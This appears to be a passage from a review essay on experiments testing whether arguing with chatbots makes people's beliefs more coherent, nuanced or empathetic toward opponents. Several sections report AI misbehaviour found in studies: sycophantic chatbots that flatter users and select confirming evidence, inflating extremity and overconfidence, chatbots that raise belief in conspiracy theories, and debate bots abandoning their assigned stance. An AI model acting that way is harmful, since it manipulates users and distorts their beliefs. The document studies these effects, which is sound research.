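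A changed belief can also affect how people feel about a group. In an experiment with 1,224 American adults, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues had a chatbot argue with believers in antisemitic conspiracy theories. The conversations reduced their belief, and people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably. One would expect this if the conspiracy theories had contributed to their hostility.

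In a debate experiment by Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, changes in political opinion did not spread in the same way. People who defended their own view against a chatbot moved toward the other side on the issue they discussed, but not on three other issues. The four topics were postal voting, public health policy, unions, and oil and gas drilling. Someone who changes her mind about postal voting has no obvious reason to reconsider oil drilling, so the lack of spillover does not make her views incoherent.

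Such opinions are correlated among Americans partly because parties bundle them. If the correlation came mainly from people reasoning from shared principles, a change on one issue might have changed their views on the others. The debate experiment is only weak evidence against this explanation, because a modest shift on one issue may leave the underlying principles unchanged, and the experiment could have missed a small spillover.

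Related beliefs can also change to fit a false belief. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots could substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. *A gateway conspiracy?*, a survey study without chatbots, found that people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 were more likely to believe six months later that there had been voter fraud in the 2020 American election. Their general tendency to believe conspiracy theories had also grown. A chatbot that promotes one false theory might therefore make others seem more plausible, and the resulting set of beliefs could be coherent.

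### Mapping a network of beliefs

A more direct approach is to measure several beliefs that bear on one another. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) represents such beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose links specify how the probability of one statement depends on another. In one example, the belief that short videos reduce people's attention span supports the belief that social media make people stupid. A change in the first belief should change the second by an amount that depends on the strength of the link.

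In one part of the study, 76 people rated a claim and several related beliefs before and after a language model argued with them about the claim. Moore and colleagues used the ratings to test how closely simulated people matched real participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers from a simulation based on a Bayesian network differed from real participants' answers by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.145 for an ordinary language model playing a participant and 0.151 for other participants with similar starting beliefs.

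Such a small advantage gives little support to the idea that people spread changes through a network of beliefs as probability theory requires. It isn't strong evidence against the idea either, because the links in the diagram may not match those in each participant's mind, and the researchers describe this comparison as a pilot. Ratings of related beliefs can show whether the beliefs moved together, but judging whether they became more coherent also requires knowing how each person thinks one belief bears on another.

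Moore and colleagues also asked participants in their main experiments for a new rating after each message. About half barely changed their ratings, while the others changed theirs substantially early on and then partly reverted. They might have reverted because their related beliefs had not changed, but the effect of the first arguments might also simply have faded.

### Moral judgments and Socratic questions

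In experiments on moral judgment, chatbots have changed people's verdicts without giving them a principle to support the new ones. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were. The chatbot argued for a more lenient judgment of acts they rated above the midpoint of the scale and a stricter judgment of acts they rated below it. The same person could therefore hear arguments for leniency about one act and strictness about another, with no common principle behind them. The ratings changed, but we can't tell from this whether they fit the participants' principles any better.

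In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five influenced people's answers even when it gave no reason. Someone who adopts a judgment this way has not reached it by applying a principle, though she may later find one that supports it.

A Socratic chatbot would ask questions that bring out conflicts among the user's beliefs. It might ask a user who supports a car ban why she rejects a peak-hour charge, restate her reason as a principle about protecting low-paid workers, and ask whether that principle also applies to the ban. She would then decide which belief to change. One of the chatbots described in *Toward Reasonable Parrots* does part of this by questioning a user's starting points.

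Opinion change would be a poor measure of such a chatbot's success, because she might resolve the conflict without changing her mind about the ban. The motivational interviewer tested by Argyle and colleagues had a weak effect on opinions, but it could in principle still have made people's views more coherent. However, a chatbot's questions are not neutral, since starting with low-paid workers challenges the ban's supporters and starting with road deaths challenges its opponents.

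Even if a chatbot helps someone sort out one set of beliefs, she may not learn to do it alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that conversations with AI made people believe less misinformation but did not leave them with a lasting ability to judge factual claims for themselves. A Socratic chatbot might do better because users do more of the reasoning themselves, but this needs testing.

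### An experiment on coherence itself

There is very little direct evidence on whether being challenged by a chatbot makes people's views more coherent. The experiments on conspiracies, political debate and defence spending measured which beliefs changed, but not how well each person's beliefs fitted together before and after. A fairly ordinary experiment with different questions could fill this gap.

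Participants would give four probabilities on each of several topics: A, B, B if A is true, and B if A is false. With the fourth answer, the laws of probability set an exact value for B instead of a minimum:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + (1 − P(A)) × P(B if not A)

The difference between the two sides would measure the person's inconsistency. If the user in the example gives B a probability of 0.1 when A is false, the right side is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. Her answer for B was 0.30, so her inconsistency is 0.44.

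The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of four chatbots. One would argue that B is more likely than the person thinks, and another that it is less likely. The third, a Socratic chatbot, would point out the conflict without taking a side, and the fourth would discuss a neutral topic. Everyone would answer the same questions before and after the conversation because, as Costello and colleagues point out, elaborating on a belief can itself expose gaps in a person's understanding. If inconsistency scores from before and after correlated at 0.5, about 300 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

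If both opposing chatbots reduced inconsistency while moving B in opposite directions, challenge would make people more coherent, but the chatbot would determine which coherent view they reached. Questions about topics the conversation didn't cover would show whether people had learned to spot conflicts themselves. Some statements should concern events whose outcomes become known within a few weeks, so that the researchers could measure accuracy. The researchers would also need to check how many people had switched to "don't know", because someone who answers 0.5 to all four questions is perfectly consistent.

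## Whether challenge makes views more nuanced

Hruschka and Appel found that chatbots made political opinions less extreme, but this may not mean the opinions became more nuanced. People may have come to see more sides of the issue, or they may only have picked a number nearer the middle. Similarly, someone who answers 0.5 to every question about probability looks perfectly moderate and consistent, but she may have weighed the evidence and found it evenly balanced, or she may have stopped thinking about it.

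### Moderate answers

On a scale from 0 to 10, attitude extremity is:

extremity = |answer − 5|

If the user who wants to ban cars moves from 10 to 7, her extremity falls from 5 to 2. If she moves from 10 to 0, her extremity stays at 5, although she has changed her mind as much as the scale allows. Average extremity also doesn't distinguish people who keep their view from people who reverse it. If ten people start at 10 and six move to 7, the average falls from 5 to 3.2 whether the other four stay at 10 or switch to 0.

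The middle of the scale is just as ambiguous. Someone torn between strong reasons on both sides and someone who doesn't care about cars or buses may both answer 5, which gives each an extremity of 0.

The user might move from 10 to 7 because she learned about the stranded nurses, came to doubt a statistic about injuries, or grew tired of arguing. Only the first of these involves a new consideration on the other side.

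### Measures of nuance

Researchers can ask people how certain they are, separately from asking their position. The user might stay at 10 but say she is only 60% sure, and a committed supporter of the peak-hour charge might be certain that the right answer on a ban is 5. Lower certainty is an improvement only if the person was too sure before.

Researchers can also measure intellectual humility. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* distinguishes humility about a specific issue from a general recognition that one's beliefs are fallible. The listening chatbot in Hruschka and Appel's experiments raised humility about a specific issue. Psychologists have considered the general kind hard to change, but the study found that a structured, reflective conversation with a language model could raise it. A chatbot may therefore not need to oppose people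 to make them humbler.

People can call themselves open-minded without being so, so it is useful to look at what they write. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) lists signs of humility in political discussion, including engaging respectfully with other perspectives, admitting that one's information may be incomplete, and asking questions that are not rhetorical. However, a writer can also do these things just to be polite, or copy them from a courteous chatbot.

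Integrative complexity, another measure based on writing, rates the structure of an argument. Trained coders usually score a passage from 1 to 7. "Cars injure people, so cities should ban them" would score 1, because it mentions only one consideration. "A ban would prevent injuries but strand some night workers" would score about 3, because it mentions two. To reach 5, the writer has to connect them, for example by explaining that the harm to night workers depends on how much the city spends on buses. Scores near 7 require a broader principle that organizes these connections. The score does not depend on whether the argument is true, so an elaborate defence of a false claim can score high.

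Researchers can also ask for two ratings in place of one. Let P be the strength of the reasons a person sees for a ban, from 0 to 6, and N the strength of the reasons she sees against it. A common formula for ambivalence, which psychologists call the Griffin index, is:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The formula averages the strength of the reasons and subtracts the imbalance between them. A torn person with P = N = 6 scores 6 − 0 = 6, and an indifferent person with P = N = 1 scores 1 − 0 = 1. The table applies the formula to five invented people.

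| Person | Support (0–10) | Extremity | P | N | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only reasons for a ban | 10 | 5 | 6 | 0 | −3 |
| Supports a ban but sees real drawbacks | 9 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Torn | 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Indifferent | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sees only reasons against a ban | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 | −3 |

The first two people differ by only one point in extremity but by 4.5 in ambivalence. If a chatbot moved the first person to the second person's views, a single question about support would not detect most of the change. If it moved her to the last person's views, her extremity and ambivalence would both stay the same, because she would have exchanged one one-sided view for another.

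Higher ambivalence is not always better. When the evidence overwhelmingly supports one answer, as it does on whether the Earth is round, a person who is torn understands less than one who is confident in that answer. The index measures nuance best on issues with serious considerations on both sides, and even there it helps to read the person's reasons.

### Agreeable and disagreeable chatbots

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, measured how extreme and how certain people's views were in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One version was instructed to validate the person's view on gun control. A disagreeable version was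 instructed to question that view and open the person up to other perspectives, so the two versions differed in both position and aim. A third group discussed gun control with an unmodified model, and a comparison group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this design with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, replacing gun control with abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

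Sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme by 2.68 points and more certain by 4.04 points, according to *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025). The disagreeable chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points relative to the comparison group. The researchers had expected the unmodified model to make people more extreme too, but it had no significant effect.

Rathje and colleagues report in their abstract that the disagreeable chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty, and Hedrih repeats this. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) write more cautiously in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the chatbots instructed to agree or disagree "sometimes" shifted attitudes. Iyer gives a figure for the fall in extremity but none for certainty, so it is unclear how much less certain people became.

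People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tried to find out what had made people more extreme. A sycophantic chatbot usually both praises the user's view and supplies facts that support it. The researchers separated the praise from the facts by testing four chatbots on 1,183 people, using GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

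| | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Supports the view with facts | Only validates the view |
| Disagreeable | Challenges the view with facts | Only disagrees |

When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the disagreeable one. Without facts, the two groups did not differ detectably. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the chat, so the selection of facts seems to influence opinions more than validation does. But the study could have missed a small effect of validation, because each group had only about 237 participants if the four chatbot groups and the comparison group were equal in size.

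This result gives some reason to think that disagreement can add nuance. Someone whose reasons all support one side will probably hear new ones from a chatbot that presents facts for the other, which should raise N in the ambivalence formula. But a chatbot that presents only opposing facts is as selective as a sycophantic one, and it may only shift someone who already knows both sides toward the opposing view. Measures of extremity and certainty cannot distinguish this shift from added nuance. Participants may not notice the selection, at least when it favours their views, since they considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

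### Do challenged people think more?

Two other experiments come closer to measuring what people consider. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about the appeal of agreeable AI, describes one by Hall and Hart. In it, 438 people each chose a relationship problem of their own and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or an unmodified one. People liked the validating chatbot more, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer answers and developed their thoughts in more depth.

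Longer answers may reflect more nuance or just a longer defence of the original view. Scoring them for integrative complexity would help distinguish the two. In this experiment, the unmodified chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, whereas the unmodified model in the gun-control experiment did not make people more extreme. The experiments measured different outcomes, which may partly explain the contrast. The topic could also matter, because a chatbot gets only one side of a user's quarrel with her partner but has been trained on a great deal of text about both sides of gun control.

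*Search or Chat?* (2026) compared a chatbot with a search engine as ways to learn about debated topics. It assessed "argument expansion" and "critical reasoning" separately from attitude change. This was sensible because 66.3% of chatbot users did not change their attitude, so measuring attitudes alone would have shown no effect on them. Among chatbot users, people with low intellectual humility did better on both outcomes than people with high humility. Search engine users showed no such pattern. Perhaps people who are normally sure of themselves benefit more from conversation, but this comparison was exploratory.

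Openness may also show in people's later discussions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, people who had first talked to a chatbot that opposed their opinion were more likely to shift their stance in a later discussion with another person. People who had talked to a chatbot that reinforced their opinion expressed more agreement with their discussion partner. Expressing agreement evidently differs from reconsidering a view, though people who shifted their stance may have been open to reasons or just easier to sway.

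### How selected evidence creates certainty

Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that sycophancy can mislead even a perfectly rational person who has no desire to hear that she is right. It is enough for her to mistake selected evidence for a fair sample.

They use a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. The player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to discover the rule behind them. Many people guess something narrow, such as "even numbers that go up by two", and test it with examples that fit, such as 8-10-12. If the real rule is broader, these examples fit it too, so the tests don't reveal the mistake.

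An invented version with small numbers shows how a rational player would reason. Suppose the narrow rule allows 10 sequences and the broad rule, "all even numbers", allows 100, including those 10. The player considers the two rules equally likely. She then sees a sequence that fits both. If the chatbot picked it at random from the sequences that obey the real rule, its probability was 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/100 under the broad one. By Bayes' rule:

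odds after = odds before × (1/10) ÷ (1/100) = 1 × 10 = 10 to 1

She is now 91% sure of the narrow rule, and a second such sequence would make her 99% sure. This is good reasoning if the sequences are random. If the broad rule is true, only one random sequence in ten would fit the narrow rule, and the first that didn't would disprove it.

A sycophantic chatbot chooses from the 10 sequences that fit the user's guess, whichever rule is real. The probability of what she sees is therefore 1/10 under either rule, and the odds should remain even. But she doesn't know this, so she grows more confident with each example.

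Batista and Griffiths also show that a population of such people would learn nothing on average. Suppose half the players guess the narrow rule and half the broad one, and each receives a sequence drawn from the rule they guessed. Those who guessed the narrow rule become 91% sure of it. Of those who guessed the broad rule, one in ten see a sequence that also fits the narrow rule, and they too become 91% sure of the narrow rule. The rest see a sequence that rules it out, so the average belief in the narrow rule among those who guessed the broad one is 9%. Across all players the average is still 50%, although nearly all are much surer than before. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use modelling and simulation to reach a similar conclusion about long conversations that end in outlandish beliefs.

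Batista and Griffiths then tested their account on 557 people who played the game with GPT-5.1. The real rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
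| No instruction (unmodified) | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The unmodified chatbot produced nearly the same results as the one told to confirm people's guesses. About 94% of its users failed to find the rule, yet their confidence rose. The contradicting chatbot made people much less confident, which was usually justified, but did not clearly help them find the rule. The 5.7 percentage point difference in success rates between the contradicting and confirming chatbots could be due to chance.

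Random sequences worked best on both counts, probably because contradictory examples are also a selected sample. If a person guesses "numbers that go up by two", the chatbot might answer with 2-8-14. That refutes the guess but still fits "numbers that go up in equal steps", another wrong rule that a random sequence would often refute. The political equivalent of a random sequence would be a fair sample of the evidence, including the parts that support the user. A chatbot that always takes the other side cannot provide that sample, even if it makes people doubt themselves.

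Dropout could explain part of the difference in confidence, since 16.1% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. But even if confidence had stayed the same among everyone missing from the random group, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

A fifth chatbot praised people's thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to choose. Of its users, 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone did no obvious harm, in line with the experiment that separated facts from validation. But the game had low stakes and a definite answer, and Batista and Griffiths point out that political beliefs may be harder to shift.

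### Sycophantic advice that brings people closer

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether advice from ordinary chatbots moves people's decisions further apart, as it would if sycophancy always pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. The study covered 1,510 Americans and 30 decisions from economics and related fields, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, how to divide money between savings and investments, and how much tax someone would owe.

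Each person faced ten of the decisions. They first stated which way they were leaning, such as toward sending the stranger a substantial amount or little. They then had no conversation, a conversation with a chatbot designed to resemble ordinary products, or one with a more sycophantic version that had instructions to make them feel confident about their leaning. The conversations lasted between two and a half and four minutes. The researchers measured the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions:

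gap = mean choice (leaning up) − mean choice (leaning down)

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it, and 62% of the considerations it raised were on the person's side. Even so, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller with a conversation than without one. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, of whom 82.3% had predicted that AI advice would widen the gap.

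The more sycophantic chatbot had a larger gap between how often it raised supporting and opposing arguments (59 percentage points, up from 29), and its conversations brought people together less. But it did not drive them significantly further apart than having no conversation.

Information seems to be the main reason for the convergence. The convergence was larger when the chatbot raised a greater share of opposing arguments or stated more facts. On decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Time spent chatting and the number of questions the chatbot asked made no apparent difference, so stopping to think probably did not cause the convergence. These are correlations across conversations, and people partly steer their own conversations.

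Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users correct for flattery. If a user knows that an adviser always overrates her plans by ten points, she can subtract ten and still learn something. Sycophancy would then distort her choice only when it exceeded what she expected. This would explain why the extra sycophancy had an effect, and why people who used AI at least weekly converged more than less experienced users.

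It may also explain the contrast with the number game, whose players had little reason to suspect that the chatbot was choosing sequences to fit their guesses. They also had less to learn, because a chatbot that confirms every guess offers no contrary evidence, whereas 38% of what the ordinary adviser raised went against the person's leaning. The amount of contrary information a chatbot supplies may therefore matter more than whether it sounds agreeable.

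People became more confident that they had made the right decision as their choices converged. For decisions with a correct answer, some of the added confidence was deserved. On matters of preference, such as how much to give a stranger, neither change shows whether people saw more sides of the question, so researchers would need to ask for their reasons to find out.

### When the chatbot changes its position

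An experiment on challenge also depends on the chatbot to keep disagreeing. *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a study by Jiang, Guo and colleagues presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human–computer interaction, tracked the positions of both the participants and the chatbot. The study randomly assigned 266 people to one of 50 controversial topics and one of three tasks. Some read a static statement against their opinion and could search the web. The others debated for at least ten minutes with a language model set up to oppose them, either a standard version or a personalized one that knew their demographic details and general views.

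People's opinions barely moved, while the chatbot's replies shifted substantially toward the position it was supposed to oppose. Personalization increased both shifts. With about 89 people per group and many topics, the study could easily have missed a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in people's opinions, so it does not contradict the larger experiments that found persuasion. But it suggests that some debates may have weak effects because the chatbot no longer offers much opposition by the later turns.

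The chatbot's change of stance is not necessarily sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* counts a shift as sycophantic only if it also makes the answer worse, and an opponent who grants a good point gives a more nuanced reply than one who never does. But personal stories seem to have prompted the shifts. Jiang and colleagues found that both people and chatbots were most likely to change their stance in exchanges where the participant told one. If a user describes how easily she gets home by night bus, the chatbot learns about only one journey, which gives it no new reason to drop its point about nurses elsewhere in the city. If it drops the point anyway, she may leave the debate surer of her view than the evidence justifies.

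Participants were also poor judges of how much the chatbot had influenced them, so asking people whether a debate broadened their minds is a weak test of nuance. A better test would have them write down the strongest reasons on each side before and after the debate, and would record which of those reasons the chatbot was still defending at the end.

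## Whether challenge increases empathy for opponents

The user who wants to ban cars could understand motorists without liking them, or the reverse, so the result of an experiment on empathy depends heavily on whether the researchers ask about understanding or liking.

### What the scales capture

| Measure | What people do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling thermometer | Rate their warmth toward opponents from 0 to 100 | Whether they understand opponents |
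| Trait ratings | Judge whether opponents are, for example, selfish or intelligent | How they would treat opponents |
| State empathy | Report how well they grasped the other perspective during the task | Whether they grasped it correctly, and for how long |
| Perspective-taking scale (trait empathy) | Describe their general habit of seeing other people's side | Political opponents in particular |

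The feeling thermometer is quick to use, but circumstances can easily affect the ratings. In an immigration experiment reported in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) found that, before any conversation began, people who expected to talk to another person rated their opponents differently from people who expected to talk to a chatbot or read a text.

People who rate their opponents' traits favourably may not treat them well. For example, someone can judge motorists to be honest and intelligent and still refuse to sit down with one.

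Many researchers also ask about the person's own side and subtract:

affective polarization = rating of own side − rating of other side

Affective polarization is the difference between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the opposing party. It can shrink because people warm to their opponents or because they cool toward their allies. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* found both effects. Its comparison group talked to a chatbot that claimed to share their party and agreed with them. A chatbot that claimed to share their party but disagreed with them reduced affective polarization by 3.1 points, mostly because people felt 2.3 points colder toward their own party. One that claimed to belong to the opposing party but agreed with them reduced it by 5.3 points, mostly because people felt 4.3 points warmer toward that party.

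After the usual kind of political argument, in which an opponent disagrees, people felt 2.3 points warmer toward the opposing party than the comparison group did. But this effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance. The researchers suspect the effect was partly due to the chatbot's instruction to stay civil.

State empathy is what a person feels during a particular conversation or task, so researchers can measure it only afterwards and need a comparison group to interpret it. Trait empathy is a lasting disposition, and its usual measure is the perspective-taking part of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire from the early 1980s. That part has seven statements about habits such as looking at everyone's side of a disagreement, and the total score usually runs from 0 to 28. A lasting disposition is unlikely to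 change in fifteen minutes, so a quick rise in the score may only mean that the conversation made people think of themselves as understanding.

On both empathy scales, people rate themselves. In a stricter test, the user would predict how motorists would answer a set of questions, and researchers would compare her predictions with their real answers.

### Defending one's own view or the opponent's

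In an experiment released in May 2026, Zhu and colleagues measured hostility, state empathy and trait empathy in 527 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The recruitment notice described the task as collecting data to train AI. Participants imagined a party where an outspoken acquaintance, played by GPT-5.1, announced a political opinion. The participants had to argue the opposite.

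The researchers randomly assigned some people to defend their own view and others to play devil's advocate against it. Some conversations were debates, in which the chatbot opened in the style of "No offense, but..." and kept trying to win. Others were discussions, in which it opened in the style of "Help me see what I'm missing..." and looked for common ground, though it did not have to compromise. The researchers also offered some participants £1 for showing the chatbot its blind spots or changing its mind.

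These choices gave eight versions of the conversation, with 469 people in total. The other 58 participants wrote an essay alone, either for or against their own view. Two weeks later, 350 of the participants returned and did the same kind of task on a new topic.

The assigned side also determined which arguments people heard. The chatbot challenged people's real opinions only when they were assigned to defend them. A supporter of postal voting who had to attack it, for example, heard the chatbot argue fluently for her own view.

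In the immediate results, people who defended their own view narrowed the difference between their ratings of the two sides by 0.21 standard deviations more than the devil's advocates did, and their opinions moved 0.20 further toward the other side. Zhu and colleagues had expected the devil's advocates to benefit more, because students who argue against their own position in classroom debates have become less polarized, and people often find the arguments they think of themselves more convincing than other people's.

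The next table compares each group that talked to the chatbot with people who wrote an essay for the same side, in standard deviations.

| Effect of the chatbot compared with an essay | Defended own view | Devil's advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in hostility (difference between the two ratings) | 0.33 (p = 0.058) | None detected |
| Opinion shift toward the other side | 0.43 | None detected |
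| State empathy | +0.74 | −0.53 |

Hostility fell more among people who defended their own view than among those who played devil's advocate. In a mediation analysis, the defenders' shift toward their opponents' opinions could account for only 15% of this difference. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's receptiveness and the correction of stereotypes may explain some of the rest.

They attribute the devil's advocates' low state empathy to the chatbot's eloquence. Hearing a seemingly knowledgeable partner support their real opinion may have discouraged these participants from reconsidering it. The essay task also matters, because people can defend their own view without considering their opponents' perspective, but they have to argue from that perspective throughout an essay against their own view.

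The published figures allow a rough comparison between the two essays. The test between the two chatbot groups suggests that people who defended their own view had about 0.2 standard deviations more state empathy than the devil's advocates. The advantage of writing the opponents' case over writing one's own is then:

0.74 + 0.53 − 0.2 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations

By the same arithmetic, people who wrote their opponents' case alone had about 0.3 standard deviations more state empathy than people who defended their own view against the chatbot. That difference could be due to chance, because so few people wrote essays. The drop of 0.53 is also imprecise, and could really be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1. Still, there is no evidence here that this kind of empathy requires a chatbot. The chatbot seems to help people who would otherwise only rehearse their own case.

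Zhu and colleagues used a language model to classify the devil's advocates' messages and found that 17.3% of these participants had not argued against the chatbot. The researchers kept them in the analysis because removing them would have left a group of unusually open-minded people, but keeping them probably made the effects of the role look weaker. The £1 bonus did not reduce the devil's advocates' hostility, but it was associated with somewhat higher state empathy (d = 0.28, p = 0.044). The researchers did not adjust this result, or many others, for multiple tests.

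Lower hostility did not bring stronger democratic commitments either. After the task, people who defended their own view against the chatbot supported democratic norms less than essay writers did (d = 0.35). The scale left little room for improvement, because 44% of the answers before the task were already at the maximum. Still, the result is consistent with the weak and inconsistent effects on respect for opponents that Argyle et al. found.

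### A delayed rise in empathy

Trait empathy among the devil's advocates did not change significantly during either session, but it rose by 0.58 points (d = 0.17) in the two weeks between them. Among people who had defended their own view, it rose by 0.44 points during the first session and did not rise further. Neither group finished the study with significantly higher trait empathy than it had at the start.

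Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation based on the sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time. For example, a reader may discount a good argument when she learns that its author is a paid lobbyist, but be influenced by it weeks later, when she remembers the argument and not its source. In the experiment, the chatbot's defence of the devil's advocates' real opinions may have at first kept their own arguments for the other side from influencing them. Those arguments may have begun to influence them later because they forgot the chatbot's defence sooner than what they had worked out for themselves.

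The evidence that challenge increases empathy for opponents is weak. The analysis was not in the researchers' preregistered plan. They examined four periods in each of two groups, and eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one false positive. Only ten essay writers were available for the comparison over time. A third of all participants did not return, and women and Republicans were more likely to drop out.

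It is also odd for a sleeper effect to appear on this scale, which measures a person's general habit of considering other people's side. Someone who remembers her own arguments against postal voting should become more understanding of its opponents in particular. To test the explanation, researchers would need to ask people two weeks later about the same topic and opponents, and check which arguments they remembered. The second session moved to a new topic, so it could not show whether feelings toward the first set of opponents had changed.

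### Why debate did no harm

Among people who defended their own view, debate reduced the gap between the two ratings by 0.34 standard deviations and discussion reduced it by 0.27, but the two effects were not detectably different. This seems to conflict with Hruschka and Appel's finding that a listening chatbot left people warmer toward an opponent than a blunt one did (d = 0.55).

The debating chatbot may have been less harsh than Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot, which had instructions to avoid receptive wording altogether. "No offense" softens a remark, and in both debate and discussion modes the chatbot ended by commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments. But the two modes differed enough to affect the devil's advocates, whose hostility fell by 0.26 standard deviations more in a discussion than in a debate. Discussion also left them with more state empathy (d = 0.27). Mildness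 alone is therefore an incomplete explanation.

The party game may have helped, because people who agree to argue with an outspoken acquaintance expect some combativeness and may not take it personally. Hruschka and Appel's participants, by contrast, had just explained a sincere opinion. No experiment has tested this explanation.

The studies also used different models. Hruschka and Appel used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and warn that results might differ with other models. GPT-5.1 may stay more considerate than GPT-4o-mini when told to win, or argue well enough to make up for a sharper manner. Testing this would require running both sets of prompts on both models.

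More of the conflict comes from the measures, beginning with their units. Hruschka and Appel's effects are in standard deviations of the change in people's ratings. The reductions of 0.34 and 0.27 are in standard deviations of the ratings themselves, which usually vary more. In Hruschka and Appel's second experiment, the listening chatbot left people about 6 degrees warmer than the blunt one. The ratings had a standard deviation of 24 degrees, so on this scale the effect is only 0.25. Their effect on trait ratings, which resemble Zhu and colleagues' measure more closely, was 0.31. If ratings before and after the chat correlated at 0.8, it converts to:

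0.31 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.20

Zhu and colleagues' intervals for the two modes imply that the advantage of discussion over debate was between about −0.3 and 0.2. Their experiment could therefore only just have missed a trait effect as large as Hruschka and Appel's.

Subtracting the rating of one side from the rating of the other can also hide irritation. If a sharp debate leaves someone in a bad mood and she rates both sides two points lower, the difference stays the same. A thermometer rating of opponents alone would show the whole drop.

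Given these points, the experiments disagree only modestly. Tone probably affects how warmly people feel toward opponents just after an argument, but its effect on their judgment of opponents is smaller and less certain.

### Talking to a typical opponent

A chatbot can also represent the other side without attacking the user's view. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,960 American partisans, in which a chatbot played a typical member of the opposing party. Participants had to find out how such people think about environmental policy or immigration, rather than win an argument.

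In one experiment, Democrats who talked to a "Republican" chatbot for ten minutes rated Republicans at 29.2 on the thermometer on average, compared with 17.0 among those who discussed cats and dogs with a chatbot and 17.1 among those who played the video game Space Invaders. After exclusions, the first group had 198 people, while the others had 244 and 237. This difference in size could be due to chance, or the quality checks may have removed more people from the first group.

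A larger experiment with 1,104 Democrats, which also measured warmth beforehand, found a similar effect of 9.75 points after only five minutes. The listening chatbot in Hruschka and Appel's second experiment raised warmth by about 3.5 points more than a neutral chat did. The experiments used different samples and asked about different people, but the larger gain came from a conversation in which people had no view to defend.

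Lira Luttges and colleagues also tested whether people understood their opponents better. They asked 500 partisans to predict how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about buying environmentally friendly products, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Democrats greatly underestimated Republicans' concern. They expected Republicans to be opposed, but Republicans' actual average was 3.73, which is moderately supportive. Republicans' predictions about Democrats were much more accurate.

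After ten minutes with a chatbot, people's predictions became more accurate by 0.39 points and they felt 4.3 points warmer. The improvement is surprising because the chatbots exaggerated. The "Republican" chatbot scored 3.08 on the same questions, expressing less concern about the environment than real Republicans did. Its score was still closer to theirs than the Democrats' guesses had been, so moving toward it made the guesses more accurate. A group whose beliefs were already accurate could become less accurate after talking to the same chatbot. This experiment had no comparison group, so part of the gain may come from answering the questions twice.

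The conversations also affected whether participants chose to talk to someone from the other party. After talking to a chatbot about immigration or pets, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans had to choose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for three minutes. Of those who had talked to the "opponent", 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the others (p = 0.025). Participants then had to do what they had chosen, so this is better evidence of willingness to engage than a rating would be.

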